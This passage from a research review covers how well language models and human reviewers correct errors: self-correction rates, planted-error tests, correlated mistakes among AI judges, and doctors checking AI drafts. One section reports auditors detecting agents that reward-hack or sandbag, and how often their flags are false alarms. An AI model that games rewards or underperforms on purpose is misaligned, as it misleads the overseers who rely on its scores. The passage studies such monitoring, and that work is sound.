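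The two Llama models fixed the same share of their errors. The larger one changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 19.1% for the smaller one, yet the larger model lost accuracy while the smaller one gained 25.5 points. Zhang calls this a base-rate effect. The smaller model started with so few right answers that losing some of them had little effect on its overall accuracy.

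However, the small model's starting score is suspiciously low. In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), a model of the same name and size solved 46.4% of a set of harder competition problems on its first attempt. Zhang's set-up may have left the model little room to work through a problem before answering, in which case the "revision" was partly its first proper attempt.

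That problem affects much of the evidence for self-correction. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared several methods and reported large average gains. On graduate-level science questions, a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. But these questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and part of the gain may have come from fixing the form of the answers. On school mathematics, the same method gained 5.3 points, while asking the model to reason step by step without correction gained 5.5. On harder mathematics, the method gained 6.7 points while step-by-step reasoning lost 2.5, so extra reasoning doesn't explain all of the method's gains. Models that already reason at length before answering gained little.

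Bilal and colleagues also report gains from combining self-correction with voting. A model writes eight solutions, criticises and revises each one four times, and gives the most common final answer. On the competition problems, a very small model got 58.0% right this way, compared with 29.4% when it voted on eight unrevised solutions. It still got 55.6% when it rewrote its solutions without criticising them first, so very little of the gain depended on the criticism. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics gained much less, from 79.0% to 81.6%.

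Models can also produce right answers that they fail to recognise. *The Self-Verification Cliff* gave GPT-5.4-mini eight attempts at each of 86 competition problems. At least one attempt was right on 54.7% of them, but the model picked a right one on only 41.9%. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, partly got around this by having models write their reasoning as separate steps, name the first wrong step, and start again from just before it. This worked far better when an outside check had already established that the answer was wrong. Without that check, the method still produced a net gain, whereas they found that existing self-correction methods can make more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

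### Better models leave less room for false alarms

A corrector that fixes a fraction c of a model's errors lowers accuracy if it spoils more than c(1 − p)/p of the model's right answers, where p is the model's accuracy before correction. For a corrector that fixes half of all errors, this break-even rate is 12.5% if the model is 80% accurate, 2.6% at 95% accuracy, and 0.5% at 99%.

When a loop revises only the answers its corrector flags, it can spoil a right answer only if the corrector flags it by mistake. The judge of legal answers described earlier caught 27 of 28 wrong answers and flagged 11 of 72 right ones. If someone rewrites every flagged answer and gets it right half the time, the rewriting fixes 13 or 14 answers and spoils 5 or 6, so accuracy rises from 72% to about 80%. If the model improves until it is right 95% of the time, and the judge and rewriter stay the same, only five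 answers in 100 are wrong, and the loop fixes two or three of them. The judge also flags about 15 right answers, and the rewriter spoils about seven of those, so accuracy drops from 95% to about 90%.

If the weekly updates work, the model's accuracy, p, rises, and a corrector that raised accuracy in spring may lower it by autumn without having changed. The correction rate may also fall, since Zhou and colleagues found that a stronger model's errors are harder to detect. There is a hint of the same pattern in self-correction. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%), while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which were right about two thirds of the time, fixed 27% and 29% of theirs. With only 30 errors, though, the true figure for DeepSeek could be anywhere from 6% to 35%.

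Making a corrector more reluctant to change answers can reduce the damage it does. Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising it. Its corruption rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points in accuracy became a gain of 0.2. A loss that large from a 2% rate presumably built up over several rounds. The gain was tiny because verifying first did little to fix errors. Zhang compared five instructions for revising the same answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and the more forceful ones added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

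Another option is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained a small classifier to select them using features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For one model on the yes-or-no questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For another model on the cause-and-correlation puzzles, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision eliminated the entire gain. Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

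The formula also assumes every mistake costs the same. If the shop loses more by spoiling a correct refund than it gains by fixing a wrong one, it should multiply g by the ratio of the two costs. The corrector then has to be even more careful.

### Rates belong to a particular set of tasks

The formula is exact, but its input rates were measured on particular models and tasks. Reitich used a few small open models, mostly on arithmetic, and Zhang's 29 models are also all open. Only the self-correction studies include the more capable commercial models, and some of these models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, already have stronger successors. None of these rates is a good estimate of how correction by a current frontier model would affect a small model's support replies.

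Even for the same two models, the rates depend on the mix of tasks. Reitich's arithmetic problems had five levels of complexity. Rates measured on an equal mix of levels predicted Mistral's accuracy after it saw Llama's solutions, with an average error of 0.8 points on new problems in the same mix. On sets from a single level, the same rates gave an average error of 7.1 points. Measuring the rates separately for each level reduced that error to 3.8 points.

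The order in which the corrector sees the answers can matter too. In another of Reitich's tests, Qwen 2.5 chose among four answers that Llama had given to each of 200 school mathematics problems. When Llama's original answer came first, Qwen mostly kept it, and replaced about 2% of the right answers with wrong ones. Shuffling the list raised that to about 8%, and raised the share of errors fixed from about 26% to 35%. Overall accuracy fell from 79.5% to 77.0%, a difference of five problems that could be chance. But much of Qwen's apparent good judgment about when to keep an answer was a preference for whichever came first.

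## How many errors does a stronger model catch, and which does it miss?

A loop that revises only the answers its corrector flags can't fix errors the corrector misses. Researchers can measure what share of errors a model catches by planting errors and counting how many it finds.

### Tests with planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each, and had AI systems review the papers. The errors ranged from statistical mistakes to unjustified claims about cause and effect. Models found a first batch too easily, so Litvak made a harder one, partly by deleting things a careful reader would want to know, such as how a study had calculated its main measure. These are some of the results:

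| System | Planted errors caught (of 100) | Review comments written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink, a paid review service | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3, a paid review service | 30 | 125 |

Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different models. With only 100 errors, a difference of a few between two systems means little. Several of these models also already have successors. The best score doesn't seem specific to psychology. Litvak cites a similar test on papers from eight subject areas, in which the best set-up found 71.6% of the errors.

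The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of the study's preregistration and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, the researchers might have tried many analyses and published the one that worked, but no system raised this possibility. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to know what should be there, whereas a false statement may contradict something else in the text.

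The shop's equivalent would be a reply that gives the right refund amount but doesn't mention that the customer must return the item first. A list of what every refund reply has to contain would probably help, as a similar list did for the critics in Yen and colleagues' experiments.

It is unclear how well planted errors represent natural ones. If real papers contain more omissions than Litvak's set, the catch rate on real errors would be lower. Litvak also used a language model to match the comments to the planted errors and only spot-checked the matches.

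GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments and caught 71 planted errors. Some of its other comments probably identified real flaws in the original papers and some were probably false alarms, but Litvak didn't count either kind.

### Noticing an error and identifying it

A corrector can notice that an answer is wrong without knowing why. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested these two abilities separately in *FindTheFlaws*. They gave models long worked solutions, some correct and some flawed, and asked whether each was correct and what, if anything, was wrong with it. Another model then compared each explanation with an expert's description of the flaw.

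The table shows the best model's result on each kind of material. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model accepts nearly all the correct solutions and few of the flawed ones. The last column covers only flawed material, so the two columns are just roughly comparable.

| Material | Telling right from flawed (F1) | Identifying the expert's flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% |
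| Solutions to graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 69% |
| Solutions to questions about theorems | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but the wrong reasons | not measured | 40% |

GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognising flawed science solutions, but worse at identifying the flaw. The hardest arguments were those that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, such as by blaming the wrong line of a broken program. Individual human experts matched the reference explanation only 26% of the time on these, so some of the flaws may be open to interpretation. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

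A wrong reply counts as caught even if the shop's corrector flags it for the wrong reason. But if the corrector identifies the refund amount as the error when the mistake is in the date, the small model may change the amount and leave the date as it was.

Errors are easier to locate with a correct solution for comparison. On the science questions, the best model working alone identified the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. OpenAI's o3, which was also given a correct solution, identified it in 79%.

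### How much finding the error helps with fixing it

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how often a model repairs an error with and without a hint. The study used o3's answers to 500 hard prompts, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash made four spoiled versions of each answer, one by swapping cause and effect, one by deleting a crucial detail, one by replacing a name or number, and one by reversing a logical condition. Two models then tried to improve the 2,000 spoiled answers.

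| Hint given to the model | Repaired by Gemini 3 Flash | Repaired by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows come from a smaller sample. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for Qwen, 42.7% without a hint and 77.9% with the full hint, but the gap is over 30 points in both sets of figures.

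For Qwen, the smaller model, finding the error was a large part of the difficulty. Knowing what the problem was raised its repair rate by about 17 points, roughly half of what the full hint added. The other half came from learning the fix, which the full hint often included, as in "you put < instead of >". So the jump from 49% to 81% overstates how much a model gains just from having an error pointed out.

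Gemini repaired most errors without help, but this may overstate its ability, because the same model had planted them. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had made the intended fix, and its judgments agreed well with human checks. The figures don't show how often the revisions introduced new errors, and the human annotators said they couldn't guarantee that there were none.

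Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested the models on real users' complaints. When the models could see the complaint, Gemini's repair rate rose from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%. These figures are much less certain than those for the planted errors, because the judge's agreement with human annotators was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

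A separate test suggests that models also struggle to recognise fixes they couldn't have made themselves. In 205 cases, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the planted error with the full hint but not without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions without knowing about the hint. It preferred the corrected revision in 54.6% of cases and the one that still contained the error in 39.0%, and called the rest ties.

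The same judge chose the original answer over its spoiled version at least 96.6% of the time. Those two texts differed in little besides the planted error, whereas two full revisions differ in many ways. Revisions made without a hint tended to change style more than content, and the judge seems to have favored them for the changes in style.

Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar weakness when it judged Qwen's revisions. It picked the repaired version 87.7% of the time if it could fix the same error unaided, but only 72.2% if it had needed the hint. When the shop has a model compare an old reply with a reviewer's correction, the model could likewise be less likely to pick the correction if it would have missed the error itself.

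### False alarms outnumber catches when errors are rare

We can't judge a corrector by its catch rate alone, because it could catch every error by flagging every answer. False alarms matter most when nearly all the answers are right, because the corrector then has many right answers it could spoil and few errors to fix.

Agent logs are a good example because most runs may be honest. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models checked logs for reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score without doing the intended work. GPT-5 caught about 98% of it but missed some subtle cases. Detection rates for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, were 71–81%, all on artificial cases. But three in five flags were false alarms.

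Even a careful auditor can produce that ratio. Suppose 2,000 runs in 100,000 involve cheating, and the auditor catches 98% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the honest runs. It catches 1,960 cheating runs and raises 2,940 false alarms. If only 200 runs involve cheating, the same auditor catches 196 and raises almost 3,000 false alarms.

A false-alarm rate of about 3% is realistic for a good detector, but some models do far worse. On the benchmark *RH-Detect* (2026), a Gemini model wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest runs and Qwen Flash 3.5%, while GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. In the first example above, GPT-5 Nano's rate would produce about 34,600 false alarms.

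When cheating is common, most flags can be right. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), researchers used a detector to look for agents that had reached their answers without doing the work. It flagged 14 of 97 runs by one model and 49 of 97 by another. People checked the 63 flags by hand and found them all correct.

The same researchers also measured missed cheating and false alarms by inserting the right answer into runs that the detector had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of 38 cases (95%) in which nothing in the run supported the answer, and wrongly flagged 2 of 45 (4%) in which code in the run had produced it. The samples are small, and inserted answers may be easier to detect than more careful cheating.

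A second model used to screen the first model's flags may simply accept them. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an AI auditor reviewed the work of chains of Claude agents. It was told that there might be no defect and that reporting none was fine. The auditor blamed an agent in 62.6% of cases where an agent had raised a false alarm about sound work, but in only 40.4% of cases with a real defect. It almost never blamed an agent unless one earlier in the chain had already raised the alarm.

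Scientific reviews also contain false alarms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether its criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers did.

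The comparison may favour the AI reviewers because they could raise at most five points per paper, while the human reviews averaged about nine. Most of the AI reviewers' mistakes came from lacking knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material spread across a long paper and its supplements, and treating minor problems as serious. A model that checks support replies could make similar mistakes, such as flagging a reply that follows an unwritten exception to the refund policy.

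### Different models make the same mistakes

Together, the 11 systems in Litvak's test missed fewer errors than any single system did, but many more than they would have if their misses were independent. Multiplying their separate miss rates gives a chance of about 1 in 6,500 that a given error would escape all of them, yet seven of the 100 errors did. Some errors are hard for every current model, so the systems' errors are correlated, meaning that two judges fail on the same items more often than their separate error rates would produce by chance.

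Counting how often two models agree isn't enough to measure this, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

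For a multiple-choice question, the observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option. If p₁(i) and p₂(i) are the probabilities they give to option i, it equals Σᵢ p₁(i) p₂(i), averaged over all the questions. The expected agreement for questions with k options is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the right option. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both happen to choose the same wrong option. If the number of options k varies, the formula uses the average of 1/(k − 1).

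Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and put all their probability on one option for each question. They would agree on about 65% of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always give the same answer. Unlike some earlier measures, CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

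Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since a weak model will differ more from a capable judge. After accounting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

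Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. If Qwen2.5-7B was also right on 41% of its free-text answers, the judge accepted at least half of its wrong answers.

Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though the comparison included only models from different developers. They didn't establish what causes this correlation.

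Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. In one set of 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices among three wrong options. In another set of 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, regardless of company.

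Random choice is a low baseline for how often two models give the same wrong answer, because question writers make some wrong options tempting, and a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models look as if they shared an error. But for a correction loop, why two models agree on a wrong answer matters less than whether they do.

Suppose the corrector answers each question itself and flags any answer that differs from its own. It misses an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. If it also gets 40% of the small model's failed questions wrong, and both choose at random among three wrong options, it would miss about 13% of the errors. If both instead pick the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, it would miss 24%.

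This also distorts accuracy measurements. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the scores of weaker models were too high, because mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct. Stronger models tended to score too low, because some of their correct answers counted as wrong when the key was wrong. If the shop estimates its small model's accuracy this way, the estimate will probably be too high.

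### A different design doesn't guarantee different errors

A checker that works differently might avoid shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Decider, with three inexpensive language models that can reason before giving a verdict. The decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. All five models judged the same material, such as essays and chatbot replies, against written criteria, with human ratings as the ground truth.

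The researchers picked 84 of Jev's most confident errors and had the three language models judge each one. The models repeated Jev's mistake in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated almost as many of Jev's errors.

Some of these "errors" are debatable. On items rated by several people, the raters disagreed with each other in 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The judges may have shared a reasonable interpretation of the criteria that led to a different rating from the raters' average. But this can't explain the errors the judges shared on items where the raters were unanimous.

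A common way to save money is to have a cheap checker judge the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a better model. In these tests, this often cut the cost by more than half, but the overlap in errors limited the gain in accuracy. With the inexpensive language models as backup, the system was never more than 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence cut-off after seeing the results. The cheap checker never passed on its confident errors, and the second model would have repeated most of them.

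### How much a panel adds

A panel of judges can average out some of its members' errors, but only to the extent that those errors differ. If the judges are equally accurate and r is the correlation between any two judges' errors, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single judge. For n independent judges it would be 1/n times. A panel of n correlated judges is therefore worth only

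n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.3, two judges are worth 1.5 and eight are worth 2.6. A hundred are worth only 3.3, and no number of additional judges can raise the total above 1/r.

A December 2026 study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues produced results in this range. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.24 and 0.33 in the formula. This estimate is rough because it assumes that one model is worth one human reviewer and that human reviewers err independently.

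The eight reviews combined still left out 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted, far more than the 7% of errors that the pooled systems missed in Litvak's test. The two figures measure different things, because Litvak's errors were definite, while a reviewer's complaint can be a matter of judgment or wrong. Human decisions at these conferences are also an unreliable standard. Kim, Yoon and colleagues cite two experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which a second committee rejected about half the papers that the first had accepted.

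When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The shop should therefore collect each checker's verdict before that checker sees the others' opinions. In another test, nine models acted as decision-makers. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of the submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read human reviews. Some difference is unsurprising, since the conferences had used the human reviews to make their decisions.

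In the study of *Nature*-family papers, pairs of AI reviewers also overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. A panel of AI reviewers would therefore offer less variety than its size suggests.

Even so, combining different models can raise the catch rate a lot if a flag from any one of them triggers a closer look. Litvak's 11 systems together caught 93 this way, while the best one caught 71 alone. But combining them also collects every false alarm. The systems wrote about 3,600 comments on ten papers, including duplicates, and someone would have to sort through them.

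### Does the corrector have to be stronger?

A weaker model can still correctly answer some questions that a stronger one gets wrong. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' labels across 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The larger models improved most where the two models' errors were least alike.

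However, each small model had already been trained on the task, and on average the small models were more accurate than the large models were at the start. A small checker trained on the shop's refund cases might have a similar advantage over a larger general model.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weaker model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the weak model solved 40.0% by itself and the strong one 71.7%. With the weak model's critiques, the strong model solved two more problems, reaching 75.0%. Another strong model improved from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following precise instructions.

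In Reitich's experiment, by contrast, a weaker model's solutions made Llama less accurate. A critique may be safer than a full solution because it gives the strong model less to copy, but these studies used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from them whether it is.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the critiques. Jin and colleagues compared revised answers with first attempts, and didn't test what happened when the strong model revised its answers with no critique. In a further test, they gave the strong model 16 attempts per question and counted a success if any final answer was right:

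| | Science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Revision with the worst critiques | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| Revision with the best critiques | 92.4% | 90.9% |

On the instruction-following test, scores rose by about ten points even with the worst critiques, which suggests that most of the improvement came from having another try. Critique quality mattered much more on the science questions. But the researchers needed the right answers to tell good critiques from bad ones.

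The same limitation applies to their training experiment, in which the strong model learned to answer as if it had already received a useful critique. Its average score on instruction-following rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, a different strong model's score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

Jin and colleagues kept only the critiques that another model-based check rated as useful and that led the strong model to a right answer. They propose weak critics for supervising models on tasks too hard for the supervisor to judge, but the supervisor would have no known right answers to filter with on those tasks. The experiment shows that weak critiques can be useful after this filtering, but it doesn't show whether a weak supervisor could do the filtering.

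## How well do human reviewers catch a model's errors?

People who check a model's work often have no second model to help them. In hospitals, for example, language models draft notes and replies to patients, and a doctor reads, edits and signs each draft. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on preparing trainee doctors to do this, points out that studies of such tools mostly measure time saved and workload, not whether doctors catch the errors. The few studies that count errors have very different results.

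### Doctors reviewing drafts

One of the better results for human reviewers comes from an emergency department in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six doctors write discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand and then, after an hour's break, edit a model's drafts for the same cases. An audit of the drafts found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted it, and the least experienced one left it in.

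With one error and six doctors reviewing it, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. The doctors also had an unusual advantage because they had all written up the same patient by hand earlier that day.

Editing didn't clearly make the notes more accurate. Three other doctors rated every note from 1 to 5 without knowing how it had been written. The drafts scored 4.45 for correctness before editing and 4.38 afterwards, and completeness fell from 4.34 to 4.23. The edited notes were more concise and still scored higher than the handwritten ones. The drops in correctness and completeness may not be real, because the raters agreed poorly on correctness and saw each draft six times. When Song and colleagues counted only the first viewing, neither drop was significant.

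A much larger study supplies a figure that reviews still cite as evidence that human review works. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, write that it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The numbers come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, who examined 217 notes that American doctors dictated in 2016. They are shares of notes with at least one error that could plausibly affect the patient's care, and two people had checked each note by the end:

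| Stage | Notes with a significant error | Significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After a professional transcriptionist edited it | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor reviewed and signed it | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors, and the doctors removed about half of the rest. The transcriptionists may have had an easier job than people who review a language model's answers. They edited for a living and could compare the text with the recording. The software's mistakes were also often nonsense, such as a patient "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry, while a language model's mistakes usually read as smoothly as the rest of its text.

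Some of the doctors seem to have signed notes they had barely read or not read at all. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they type a row of question marks for the doctor to replace, and 16 of the signed notes still contained these marks. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

Doctors did worse when they reviewed a language model's drafts in a simulation. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the replies contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts on average, so about 53 of the 80 flawed replies would have reached a patient with the error. Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors. Only one doctor fixed all four, yet 90% considered the drafts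 trustworthy.

In daily practice, clinicians may ignore a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that use was low in pilots and that clinicians needed to edit nearly all drafts before sending them. So fewer errors probably reach patients than the simulation suggests, but these figures don't show how often clinicians catch errors in the drafts they do use.

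### Why omissions are harder to see

Human reviewers, like the AI systems in Litvak's test, can notice an omission only if they know what the note should contain. Working that out is much closer to writing the note than to checking it, so checking for omissions loses most of its usual advantage of being easier than writing.

AI-written notes also often leave things out. O'Kane and colleagues cite estimates that 1.47% of the sentences in these notes contain something invented, while 3.45% of the sentences in the consultation's transcript contain something the note omits. Of the inventions, 44% are serious enough to change a diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. These figures imply that about 0.65% of note sentences contain a serious invention and 0.58% of transcript sentences contain a serious omission. Since a transcript usually has many more sentences than the note,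 serious omissions are probably more numerous.

In one example from the dictation study, a doctor prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "as needed". The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The signed note looked like a normal prescription for a fixed dose every four hours. Across all the notes that Zhou and colleagues examined, missing-word errors fell to 4.7% of their original number, and other errors fell to 3.7%. The difference is small, but the transcriptionists had a recording that contained the missing words, while a doctor who reviews an AI summary from memory has no recording to check.

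The Seoul audit found six omissions in the 50 drafts. The six doctors had also written notes by hand for those cases, and 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the draft. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the missing items weren't very important, which may be right. But it also means that more than half the time, the reviewer hadn't thought to include the item either, and so was unlikely to notice that the draft lacked it.

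### When research makes a reviewer more confident in a wrong answer

A reviewer who doesn't know the subject can look things up. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works, using 106 freelancers in the UK and 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation involving Lojban, an invented language.

The participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second estimate. They were warned that the model was usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a third estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%.

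When GPT-4 was wrong, seeing its answer made participants more confident in it, and researching the question made them more confident still. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote that, since nothing specifically disputed the AI's answer, it had to be correct.

A reviewer's failure to find an error is some evidence that an answer is right, but often not much. Suppose a reviewer is 75% sure that an answer is right, and their search would expose one in five wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If they find nothing, their confidence should rise only to 79%. If they expose an error, it should drop to zero. Averaged over all the wrong answers, their confidence should therefore fall from 75% to about 63%.

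In the experiment it rose, so the participants probably gave too much weight to whatever agreed with the model, which Recchia and colleagues call confirmation bias. But the experiment included only 12 wrong answers, and some of the rise could come from a few questions on which the easily found web pages are misleading.

The research helped participants somewhat in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, since their confidence rose less when the model was wrong. But it didn't help enough to make them useful as a check. Those who worked without further help got 74% of the questions right, and they would have got 75% by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. If they fixed 20% of its wrong answers, for example, they must also have changed about 8% of its right answers to wrong ones.

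The other half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They got 73% right, which isn't significantly different from 74%. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions after chatting freely with GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. A second group also read the model's arguments for both answers before deciding. They scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

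These reviewers were lay people working on specialist questions, and Recchia and colleagues caution that experts might show less of this bias. The models are also old. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but there is no obvious reason a lay reviewer would find the rest easier to spot.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Anthropic's 2022 study of how to supervise more capable systems found that people who talked to a model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model, which suggested that ordinary people could supervise a system that knew more than they did.

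Recchia and colleagues found in the transcripts that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. Participants did best when they sent no messages. One wouldn't expect this if cross-examining the model produced the right answers. A simpler explanation is that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

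The transcripts fit that explanation but don't prove it. Even people who examined the model's claims carefully would have longer conversations about harder questions and get more of them wrong. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern in the study's other task, which asked about long stories that participants didn't have time to read. That also fits the explanation, since participants would have known few of those answers themselves.

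The strategy can make the reviewer and model more accurate together than either is alone. Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-option questions, and a model gets 75 right. Alone, the reviewer would get about 70 right by guessing on the other 60. If the model's 25 errors are spread evenly, ten of them fall among the questions the reviewer knows. The reviewer corrects those ten, raising the total to 85.

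Now suppose the model improves until it gets 95 right, while the reviewer can still answer the same 40. The model's five remaining errors will tend to be on hard questions, and quite possibly none will be among those 40. If so, the reviewer catches nothing, and the pair gets 95 right, the same as the model alone.

The same thing could happen at the shop. A reviewer who knows the refund policy by heart will catch every reply that misquotes it. Once the small model has learned the policy, its remaining mistakes might concern customs charges or a payment company's rules, and the reviewer would approve those replies because they sound right. As the reviewer flagged fewer replies, the shop's records would make it look as if the model had stopped making mistakes.

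### Trust doesn't adjust without feedback

A reviewer who can't judge an answer might still learn from experience how much to trust the model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 deliberately difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. In a trial run, people got 47% right, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

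Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, spending up to five minutes on each. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation measured how much the participant still trusted the assistant.

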